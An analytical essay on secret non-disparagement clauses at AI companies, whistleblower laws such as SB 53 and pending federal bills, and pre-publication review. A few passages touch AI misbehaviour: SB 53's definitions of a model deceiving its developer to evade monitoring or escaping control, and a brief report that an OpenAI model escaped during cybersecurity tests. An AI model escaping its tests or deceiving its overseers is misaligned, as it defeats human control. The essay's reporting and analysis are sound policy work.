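In a 23 May memo reported by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. The company also promised to remove the clause from its standard paperwork. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees, because OpenAI made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to disparage the employee.

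Contract law probably didn't require that exception. One party can normally give up a promise made for its own benefit while still keeping its own promises, so OpenAI could have released these people and continued to refrain from disparaging them. The exception mattered because senior people are the most likely to negotiate mutual terms. In a reply to the *Canaries* post, Piper said that the group included Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI executives who now lead Anthropic. The release may therefore not have covered some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI's leaders made decisions.

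### Why a threat can work without being carried out

OpenAI said in its defence that it had never cancelled anyone's equity. The threat to do so could still have been effective, since OpenAI would only have had to carry it out against people who defied it.

Suppose a researcher has $2 million in vested equity and wants to publish a critical essay. Even if she thinks there is only a 2% chance that the company would cancel her shares over it, her expected loss is $40,000 before legal fees. The essay would earn her nothing and mostly benefit strangers. The threat can therefore deter her from publishing at no cost to the company.

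The ban on revealing the agreement made it harder for her to judge how serious the threat was, because she couldn't safely ask former colleagues whether OpenAI had ever enforced it. Job applicants couldn't bargain over a term they had never heard of, and a court was unlikely to examine a clause that nobody openly broke.

The seven-day deadline had a similar effect, because a lawyer with enough time might have told her that the agreement was weak. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned. Beth Barnes, who had signed and went on to lead research at the evaluator METR, said she later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. She and Hilton thought that suing someone over reasonable criticism would have badly damaged OpenAI. Even so, a signer who knew all this might not want to be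 the one to test the agreement in court.

The number of people the clause silenced is much less certain. Barnes wrote in a comment on the *Canaries* post that, as far as she could recall, the financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she cared more about her reputation for keeping agreements. In her experience, three other things held critics back more: confidentiality agreements, the informal ways a company can make life harder for a critic or her friends, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. Hilton suspected that some signers had never noticed the clause. These are two people's impressions, but they suggest that a company that only removes its non-disparagement clause will still hear less criticism than it should.

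### Share sales

A company can also put pressure on departing employees by controlling when they can sell their equity. When one departing employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his units. It told him instead that people who did not sign would be unable to sell in future tender offers. Altman's statement that the company had never taken back vested equity would still have been true, because the employee would have kept his units, but he might have been unable to sell them for years.

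This leverage can outlast any non-disparagement clause. OpenAI's incorporation documents gave it absolute discretion over who could join a tender offer, so it could exclude a critic without a rule against criticism. It also didn't have to give a reason, which would make retaliation hard to prove. Former employees face this pressure at every tender offer until they have sold all their shares. Barnes eventually sold all her OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict of interest with her work at METR, but she had to wait for an opportunity. In the meantime, the company did not let her donate the shares or give them to a colleague.

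The May 2024 memo didn't promise former staff that they could take part in future share sales. When asked about this, OpenAI said that former employees had been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it didn't expect this to change. This answer covered people who had joined a competitor, but not those who had criticised the company or refused to sign. In June 2024 OpenAI said that current and former staff would have the same limits in its share sales. This was an improvement, though OpenAI could reverse a policy more easily than a contractual right.

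The simplest protection in a private company is a written right for every former employee to sell their equity whenever other former employees can, at the same price and up to the same limit. If the company wants to exclude someone, such as for proven theft, it should have to give written reasons that the person can challenge before someone independent of management.

### Trying to find out who was still bound

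After the May memo, outsiders could not tell whom OpenAI had released from the agreement, because anyone still bound by it was forbidden to say so. The *Canaries* post proposed a workaround based on the warrant canary, a notice in which a company states that it has never received a secret government order for its customers' data. If the company later receives one, it may not be allowed to say so, but it can take the notice down. Similarly, former OpenAI employees who were free to speak could announce it, which would make the others' silence more noticeable.

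The post listed former staff and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported their release. Some people on the list now had jobs assessing AI companies, including Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. This was a reasonable concern, because an official who has secretly promised never to criticise a company can't credibly assess it, even if she never thinks about the promise.

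The count was a poor measure of how many people were still bound. Several people named in the post wrote in to say they had never signed, and their names were removed. One man who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 had received his release but noticed that he was apparently still forbidden to mention the clause it released him from. He kept quiet until the company's HR department gave him permission. Others probably didn't care enough to announce their release, or didn't want to join a public fight with a former employer.

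Piper's contacts were better evidence. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the memo, and all of them, along with many others, later told her that OpenAI had released them. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 without a mutual clause and had not received the email. People who left before 2019 didn't reliably get one, but in every case she knew of, they could get a release by asking. Her sample leaned toward people willing to talk to a journalist, but she was probably right that OpenAI had released nearly everyone it said it would. If so, hundreds of people were free to announce their release and only a handful did, so a former employee's silence was almost no evidence that they were still bound.

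A company can disclose its exit terms far more easily than its former staff can. It can publish its standard agreement, the number of people under non-standard agreements, and a statement that anyone may reveal what they signed.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

In mid-2024 a member of the same online community wrote that Anthropic had also asked people to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said Anthropic had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that people who had already signed could now say so, and that the company would not enforce the clause against anyone raising safety concerns.

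McCandlish also said that some older agreements had been "unclear" about whether the people who signed them could mention the agreements. Former staff objected that theirs had clearly forbidden it, and the company then said it wasn't denying this. A firm that corrects its exit terms should describe the old ones exactly, because the people who signed them will notice any errors.

The best account from someone who signed such an agreement comes from Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind. He left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months and accepted a cash payment in a separation agreement that contained a mutual non-disparagement clause and a promise to keep the agreement's existence secret. He had no equity to lose. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, which he thought was unusual and to its credit. He negotiated other terms but didn't challenge the non-disparagement clause, and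 later felt he had undervalued his freedom to speak. When he asked to be released in 2024, Anthropic agreed.

Nanda's next comments were fairly mild. He said he was broadly a fan of Anthropic and had recommended that friends do safety work there, although he worried that it was pushing AI capabilities forward and making the race between companies worse. A reader who learned that he had been under a secret clause might have imagined much harsher criticism, so the clause Anthropic had paid for made his qualified endorsement worthless to the company.

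Anthropic's terms were better than OpenAI's in the respect that matters most, because an employee who refused to sign lost only an extra payment and kept everything she had earned. At both companies, outsiders couldn't know the non-disparagement promise existed. Limiting the 2024 waiver to "safety" also left a gap. A complaint about a company's lobbying may or may not count as a safety complaint, and a former employee who is unsure how the company would classify it might stay silent.

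### What the companies use now

The fullest public comparison comes from companies' own answers, dated November 2025, to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's AI safety index (2025). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked whether the companies' agreements contained non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI risks.

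| Company | Known terms | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Says it has no clauses that could deter such disclosures | Whether older mutual agreements are still in force |
| OpenAI | Says it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific, mutual agreements; confidentiality clauses may limit public statements but not internal reports or reports to regulators | Who has signed a mutual agreement |
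| Google DeepMind | Says its clauses limit only public disclosure | Whether they forbid criticism or only the release of confidential information |
| Meta | Did not take part in the survey | Its current standard terms |
| xAI | Took part but appears to have left this question blank | Its current standard terms |

The survey question combined two very different kinds of clause, so Google DeepMind's "yes" may refer only to ordinary protection of secrets. Anthropic's "no" is surprisingly broad for the same reason, since almost any confidentiality agreement could deter someone. OpenAI's answer is the most informative of the three because it included an explanation. It also shows that the May 2024 exception had become a continuing practice. Fortune reported in December 2025 that Meta was the only one of five American companies that did not respond to the survey.

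Meta also provides the clearest recent example of a company enforcing such a clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left and published a critical memoir years later. According to the British MP Louise Haigh, Meta obtained an order barring her from disparaging the company, and she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded Haigh's claim and Meta's reply that Wynn-Williams had signed voluntarily and must keep to the agreement. Her case isn't about AI safety, but it gives anyone weighing a similar clause at an AI company reason to think the clause could be enforced.

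### What the law forbids

Several US laws make non-disparagement clauses unenforceable or illegal in particular situations, but no single law bans them outright. A researcher worried about an AI system may not be covered by any of these laws.

The strongest federal rule protects people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible breach of securities law, and merely threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can count as impeding. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reports that the SEC brought 32 cases over such attempts between the start of its whistleblower programme in 2011 and November 2024, 11 of them in the 2024 fiscal year. The largest penalty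 was $18 million, which would have been about 0.02% of OpenAI's valuation of about $80 billion when the story broke.

Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's exit terms, as The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* noted. But the SEC's whistleblower rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. It might protect a researcher who reports that her employer misled investors about its safety testing, but it doesn't protect one who tells a newspaper that the testing was inadequate.

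The National Labor Relations Board enforces workers' right to act together over pay and conditions. In 2023, in a case about the Michigan hospital McLaren Macomb, it ruled that an employer breaks the law simply by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms that require workers to give up this right. The Future of Life Institute reports that the board has also found Meta's clauses illegal. These rulings generally don't protect supervisors, and they concern working conditions, which may not include a safety researcher's concerns about what a model could do to the public. New board members can also overturn earlier rulings.

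California, where most of these companies are based, sets stricter limits. Since 2022, separation agreements may not stop anyone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and a non-disparagement clause must state that exception. The employer must also tell departing workers that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have met that minimum, so a lawful deadline may still be a poor one. A newer state law, SB 53, forbids contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law to the authorities. Neither law gives researchers a general right to publicly criticise a decision that is lawful but reckless.

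Most of the specialists whom the GAO interviewed said that overly restrictive or unclear agreements discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. They explained that this can happen even when a court would refuse to enforce the agreement, because the people who signed it often don't know it's unenforceable. Some also pointed to the cost of a lawyer and the fear of a long case. The GAO spoke to only six outside organisations, chosen for their experience in this area, and it didn't measure how many reports employers had prevented. But the finding fits what happened at OpenAI, where people didn't openly break an agreement that a court probably would not have enforced.

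A company shouldn't defend an overbroad clause by saying that the law already overrides it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles many US retaliation complaints, sensibly won't approve a settlement between a worker and her employer unless the text leaves her free to report to the government in future. It offers a template that says so explicitly.

### The case for such clauses

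Non-disparagement clauses were common long before AI safety became a widespread concern. In *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* (2024), employment lawyer Christine Shen calls them standard in separation agreements, although she wants employers to give them up. Most companies that use them are trying to end a dispute, and they have some good reasons.

A company that pays severance wants assurance that the dispute is over. A dismissed employee may not know all the reasons she lost her job, and one of them may be a colleague's private complaint. If she tells her story in public, the company can't correct it without exposing the colleague or inviting a lawsuit. Suing her for defamation over false statements is slow and expensive. The employee may also want to keep the dispute quiet. Under a mutual non-disparagement clause, her former managers promise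 not to disparage her to her next employer, and she gets money she was not otherwise entitled to. She can turn down the agreement if she would rather speak.

This is a decent argument for a non-disparagement clause in some dismissals. It doesn't justify OpenAI's clause, which applied to people who had resigned without any dispute and offered them only what they already owned. It also doesn't justify keeping the clause secret, because the parties can keep the reasons for a dismissal private and still disclose that they agreed to do so.

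Preventing false claims is a weaker reason for a non-disparagement clause than it seems, because careful people are the least likely to make false accusations and probably the most likely to obey the clause. An employer that only wants to stop lies could ask departing employees to promise not to lie, but this would add little to existing law and would let the employer threaten to sue for breach of contract over any disputed fact.

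A non-disparagement clause can also harm people who never signed it. When a salesman agrees not to criticize his former employer, the two of them bear most of the consequences, but if a safety researcher agrees not to say that a model is dangerous, members of the public may suffer for it, and severance pay doesn't compensate them. Making the clause mutual doesn't solve this, because the company's promise not to criticize the researcher protects only the researcher.

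Companies should replace broad non-disparagement clauses with separate terms for each purpose. A release of legal claims ends the lawsuit, an agreed reference protects the employee's job prospects, and a narrow promise not to discuss the circumstances of one dismissal can protect colleagues. A company can have all of these without restricting anyone's opinion of its safety practices.

### A clause taken apart

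The following clause is invented, but each part has a counterpart in the terms OpenAI used before May 2024.

> The Employee may keep her vested units only if she signs this agreement within seven days. She will never make a negative statement about the Company to anyone, and she will not reveal that this agreement exists. If she breaks either promise, she will pay for all resulting losses, and the Company may cancel her units or bar her from selling them.

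The condition that she must sign to "keep her vested units" turns pay she has already earned into a payment for silence. "Seven days" leaves her little time to find a lawyer, and the company gains nothing legitimate by rushing her. "Never" makes the ban outlast any dispute the parties might be settling. A "negative statement" may be true and based entirely on public information. "To anyone" includes regulators, which exposes the company to a case under Rule 21F-17. Keeping the promise to hide the agreement would mislead everyone who later relies on her judgment. Liability for "all resulting losses" could bankrupt her, so even a tiny chance of enforcement matters. The final words give the company a second penalty in case the first is illegal.

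A better version would be:

> The Employee keeps her vested units whether or not she signs this agreement, and whatever she says about the Company. She may sell them whenever other former employees may, on the same terms. The Company will pay her $[amount], which it does not already owe her, and in return she gives up the legal claims listed in Schedule A. Nothing in this agreement restricts criticism of the Company. She will protect the confidential information described in Schedule B, but she may still report any concern to a public authority without telling the Company first. Either party may publish this agreement, except for the amount she receives for giving up those claims. She has 21 days to decide whether to sign, and the Company will pay up to $[amount] for a lawyer of her choice.

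Schedule B needs the most care, because a vague description of confidential information could bring back most of the restrictions that paragraph 3 removes. The 21-day period should cause little trouble, since US law already requires at least that long when a worker aged 40 or over waives age discrimination claims. If the employee's dismissal involved a colleague's complaint, the parties could add a promise not to name the colleague or describe the complaint in public.

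The new wording would achieve little if it appeared only in the exit agreement. OpenAI's incorporation documents also gave it power over equity, so a company has to amend its own incorporation documents and share plan to match paragraph 1. It should also release people from old agreements in a form they can rely on. OpenAI released Barnes by email, but her original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both parties, and she was unsure what legal effect the email had. A one-page release, signed by the company and ready for her signature, would have removed the doubt.

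## Deciding what may be disclosed, and to whom

Even a researcher with a fair exit agreement has promised to keep some things confidential. Whether she should share them depends on what they are and who will receive them. Emailing her manager a method for defeating a model's safeguards does little harm, but publishing it in a newspaper could do a lot. The law also treats these audiences differently. It protects many reports to managers and regulators, but in the United States it gives almost no protection to public statements.

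### Four kinds of confidential information

Confidentiality agreements often cover everything a company hasn't published. That includes at least four kinds of information, and the company's case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A cheaper training method is a typical example. Researchers can make most safety complaints without revealing trade secrets. When they can't, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals one in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't clearly cover reporting a danger that breaks no law, and it doesn't cover telling a journalist.

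Security-sensitive details would help someone attack the company or misuse its models. They include working methods for getting around a safeguard and flaws in the servers that hold a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model). A critic can usually give the conclusion without the method. For example, a critic can tell the board that a filter on biological weapons questions failed in 40% of tests, and the board doesn't need to see the questions that got past it.

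Personal data includes customers' conversations with a chatbot and colleagues' medical or disciplinary records. A critic should remove names and other identifying details unless the recipient needs them to investigate.

Finally, some facts are merely embarrassing, such as a skipped test or a broken promise of computing power. Companies have a reason to keep internal arguments private, because people won't voice half-formed doubts if they expect to read them in the press. That is a good reason not to quote colleagues, but a weak reason to hide that a test was skipped.

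The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lets a developer redact the safety documents it must publish to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Companies could limit their confidentiality agreements to the same grounds, which would leave staff free to discuss everything else.

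### A manager

An employee can show her manager almost anything, since he usually has access to it already. The exceptions are mostly personal, such as a colleague's complaint about him. If the company has restricted information about a security flaw to the few people fixing it, she should take any concern about the flaw to one of them.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, forbids employers from punishing employees for telling a manager or a government agency about something they have reasonable cause to believe is illegal. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also protects some reports of dangers that are not illegal.

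This extra protection applies only at a frontier developer, which SB 53 defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, listed only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classified only OpenAI as large.

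The list is probably longer now. Anthropic, Google and Meta all earn far more than $500 million, so one large enough training run makes any of them a large frontier developer. But SB 53 doesn't create a public register, and companies seldom publish how much computing power they used. An employee may have to work out whether the law covers her employer from what she knows about the training run.

She must also be a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

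- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

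Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. A security engineer probably does too, because she helps prevent theft of the weights. A product engineer who happens to find an alarming result may not, and LawAI expects that courts may have to decide who qualifies. Limiting the protection to safety staff should produce better-informed reports, but it leaves out people who discover a danger they weren't assigned to look for.

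A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. If a criminal directs a model to attack a hospital network, the risk may fall outside the definition even when more than 50 patients die.

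The 50-person threshold applies to the size of the possible disaster. If a researcher sees a 1% chance that a model will help someone kill 1,000 people, the number to compare with 50 is 1,000, even though the expected number of deaths is only 10. The 1% affects whether the risk is "material", a word SB 53 doesn't define. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter people, since nobody can calculate the harm from a new AI system very precisely.

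The employee can be wrong, but she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals the danger. This generally means having facts that would persuade a reasonable person in her position, not just a sincere hunch. Large developers, however, must let covered staff use an anonymous internal channel as long as they act in good faith. Someone could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her employer identified and punished her.

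Reporting a breach of SB 53 is often easier because it requires no estimate of deaths, and any employee can do it under the older law. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it, so any safety test they commit to in the framework becomes a legal duty. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power would count as reporting a breach only if OpenAI had promised that computing power in such a framework. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

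### The board

Directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality, so protecting a trade secret is seldom a good reason to withhold information from them. They rarely need the technical details of a security flaw, but they need to know what it would let an attacker do and how long managers have known about it. Managers shouldn't edit the memo before directors read it, especially if it criticises those managers.

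The law is less clear about which directors count as lawful recipients. Inside the company, SB 53 protects reports to a person with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A director of the employing company probably fits the first description. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit parent's board, so a lawyer could argue that its members have no authority over the corporation's staff. A company can remove the doubt by naming such a committee as an authorised recipient in its policies.

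### A regulator

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's Attorney General or to "a federal authority". The statute doesn't define the second term, and LawAI warns that it may not include members of Congress. No federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risk, so an employee who reports to one may find that nobody there is responsible for handling her report.

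Companies must separately report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. SB 53 counts theft of model weights as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt, which is a narrower definition than the one it uses for covered employees. A theft that causes only financial loss can therefore bring a security engineer under the whistleblower rules without requiring her employer to report it.

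The Hugging Face break-in shows how much can fall outside the reporting duty. Sayidali and colleagues describe how the OpenAI model escaped during cybersecurity tests. If the break-in injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, OpenAI had to report it only if the model had deceived the company in a way that met the fourth definition. Even then, the exception for tests might have applied.

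Covered employees' reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing the reports to other parts of government. Companies therefore can't reasonably object that such reports would expose their secrets. Employees get less assurance, since LawAI found no requirement that these outside channels protect their anonymity.

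The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for other breaches, such as failing to report an incident. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat, because she can seek damages and legal fees. She can also ask for a court order protecting her while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the employer's conduct would discourage her colleagues from speaking up.

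An earlier draft of SB 53 went further than the final law by protecting contractors as well as employees, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The California State Assembly recorded that the bill's backers narrowed it to address opposition, for instance by dropping mandatory independent audits. The San Francisco Public Press reported that opponents had objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions, but it couldn't establish who had influenced the late changes. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticised the final law but welcomed its requirement to tell staff about their rights.

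### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's in important ways. Section 740 of its Labor Law, in its current form since January 2022, covers former employees and individual contractors. It protects them when they report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no law has been broken. LawAI notes that serious harm to one person can be enough. Whistleblowers must usually try to alert their employer before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger.

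New York's frontier AI statute, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An employee who reports that her company missed the 72-hour deadline should then be able to rely on section 740, because she would be reporting a violation of law.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers an even wider group, including contractors, job applicants and shareholders, and protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Protection for relatives would matter in San Francisco too, where LawAI notes that both partners in a couple often work in AI. Under the AI Act's timetable, the directive has applied to reports of breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. The European AI Office has its own whistleblowing channel.

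The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, so it doesn't cover a report of a danger that involves no breach. But the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. A researcher in Paris or Dublin can rely on her country's version of the directive. One employed in California by an American company probably can't, even if the company sells the model she worked on in Europe.

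| Law | Whom it protects | Dangers that break no law | Statements to the public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Employees | Only catastrophic ones, reported by covered employees | Not protected | In force; SB 53 since January 2026 |
| New York: section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Not protected | In force in this form since January 2022 |
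| EU: Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and others | No, but ignoring a danger may be a breach | Protected under certain conditions | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Not protected | Pending |

### The federal bill

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would give AI workers nationwide protection closer to New York's. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect reports to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. A worker could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure "to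 appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the department hadn't made a final decision after 180 days, she could take the case to a jury in federal court. A successful claimant would get her job back and twice her lost pay, plus compensation and legal costs. Her employer couldn't make her sign these rights away or take the dispute to private arbitration first.

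Federal employees have been protected under a similar standard for decades, and courts have not required them to show that a catastrophe was likely, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in favour of the bill to the chairman of the Senate health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over it.

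Some of the most detailed objections to the bill come from people who want it to pass. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that the words "failure to appropriately respond" would require a worker to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. An employer could cite almost any response as a defence. They may overstate the burden, because the bill protects conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate. But the wording creates another problem, because the first person to notice a danger may report it before her company has had any chance to respond, and then there is no failure for her to report. Deleting the phrase, as they recommend, would solve both problems.

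They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws, which currently contain most of the specific duties. Otherwise a researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 would often have to rely on state protection alone. They propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum would be $5 million, 500 times California's maximum fine for retaliation.

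Employers have their own reasons to object to the bill. It covers more than frontier developers, and its definition of AI is broad enough to include a bank's loan-scoring system. It would also let a worker disclose trade secrets to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, who wouldn't have to keep them confidential. The broad scope seems tolerable because the reported danger must still be substantial and specific. The concern about trade secrets is more serious, but Congress could address it by naming a few committees with secure procedures to receive sensitive technical material.

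In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley also tried to pass his standalone whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure is fast, but a single senator can stop it by objecting, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* explains. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill may have been one of them.

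The bill was still pending on 5 November. If the protections don't pass, either alone or in the defence bill, before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That needn't hurt a bipartisan bill, but it will change who decides which bills get a hearing.

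Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken existing protections. It would stop states from imposing duties such as incident reporting on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, expected it to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But according to a summary Trahan published in November, the bill would let more protective state laws stand. If Congress did remove California's reporting duty, an employee could no longer report that her company had broken it, even if the whistleblower section of SB 53 survived.

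### An outside evaluator

A third-party evaluator can often understand a technical warning better than a regulator can, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures. An employee who sends an evaluator confidential test results without permission therefore takes the same kind of legal risk as someone who leaks to the press. The company can remove this risk by authorising staff to speak to a named evaluator about anything within the scope of the evaluator's work. This helps even when the evaluator can't publish what it learns, because it may then know which test to run next.

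An employee without such permission can still ask a general question. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the nonprofit that published the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously consult independent experts without revealing confidential information. An expert does not need to know which company produced a test result to say whether that kind of result would be alarming.

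Evaluators' staff have little protection. They might discover that a developer published only its favourable results or misled a regulator, but they usually work for the evaluator and have no contract with the developer. SB 53 doesn't protect them, and the federal bill probably doesn't either. The developer can also cut off the evaluator's access. Companies may need to do this when a tester breaks the rules, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a tester lost access for that reason or for finding something inconvenient.

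Financial law had the same gap. After the Enron scandal, Congress protected public-company employees who reported fraud, but officials read the law so narrowly that they dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also covered contractors' employees. To avoid a repeat, Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement, whether or not the developer pays them.

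### The press and the public

No law described here protects an American researcher who takes confidential safety information straight to a newspaper. SB 53 doesn't protect her even if the danger is imminent. She can generally give her opinion and discuss public information, unless she signed a non-disparagement clause. Facts that are merely embarrassing usually aren't trade secrets, but a broad confidentiality agreement may still cover them, and her former employer could sue her for breaking it.

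The EU directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances. A person is protected if she has reported to an authority, whether or not she also reported internally, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, normally three months. She can go public without reporting first if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that an authority would probably ignore or conceal it or expose her to retaliation.

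Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include similar conditions, with an exception for classified information. They acknowledge that this would be new in the United States. Companies could fairly object that a researcher who has lost an argument will often believe that further reports are futile. A fixed deadline reduces that problem, because anyone can check whether three months have passed. Even after the deadline, the law should protect the researcher only for revealing what the public needs to understand the danger. People may need to know that a company released a model despite its ability to help make a pathogen, but they don't need the instructions for making one.

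### Review before publication

Researchers who still work at a company usually need its permission to publish. The company may review a paper to remove a trade secret or a dangerous detail, but it can use the same review to hold back an unwelcome finding.

Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to The American Bazaar, he said in an internal message that he had grown frustrated because the company was becoming more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use. In December, WIRED reported that he saw a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should both discuss the problems AI causes and build solutions to them. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain why a company would delay publishing a sound study of those problems.

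Cunningham's account suggests that the review favoured certain conclusions. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for human-level AI, made a milder complaint when he left in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and its publications so closely examined from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on every subject he cared about. He considered some restrictions reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's own, but they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be more independent and thought he could do some of his work better outside the industry.

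A biased review can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's economists complete 20 equally good studies, and half of them find that AI harms workers. If the company approves nine of the ten favourable studies and three of the ten unfavourable ones, readers will see 12 studies, 75% of them favourable. They can't correct for this unless they know how many studies the company held back.

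Universities have dealt with a similar conflict for a long time. They often let a corporate sponsor delay a paper for 30 to 60 days so that it can apply for patents, but many refuse to let it suppress the results. An AI company could adopt these terms:

1. Reviewers may require changes only to protect trade secrets, security, personal data or a legal obligation, and must mark the passages concerned. They may criticise the paper's conclusions but can't require the author to change them.
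2. The company answers within 15 working days. If it doesn't, the author may publish, unless a reviewer has identified a specific security risk in writing.
3. The author can appeal to a qualified person outside the management chain that refused permission, who decides within another ten working days.
4. An author whose paper the company refuses may say so publicly, without revealing the protected details.
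5. Each year the company publishes the number of papers it approved, delayed and refused.
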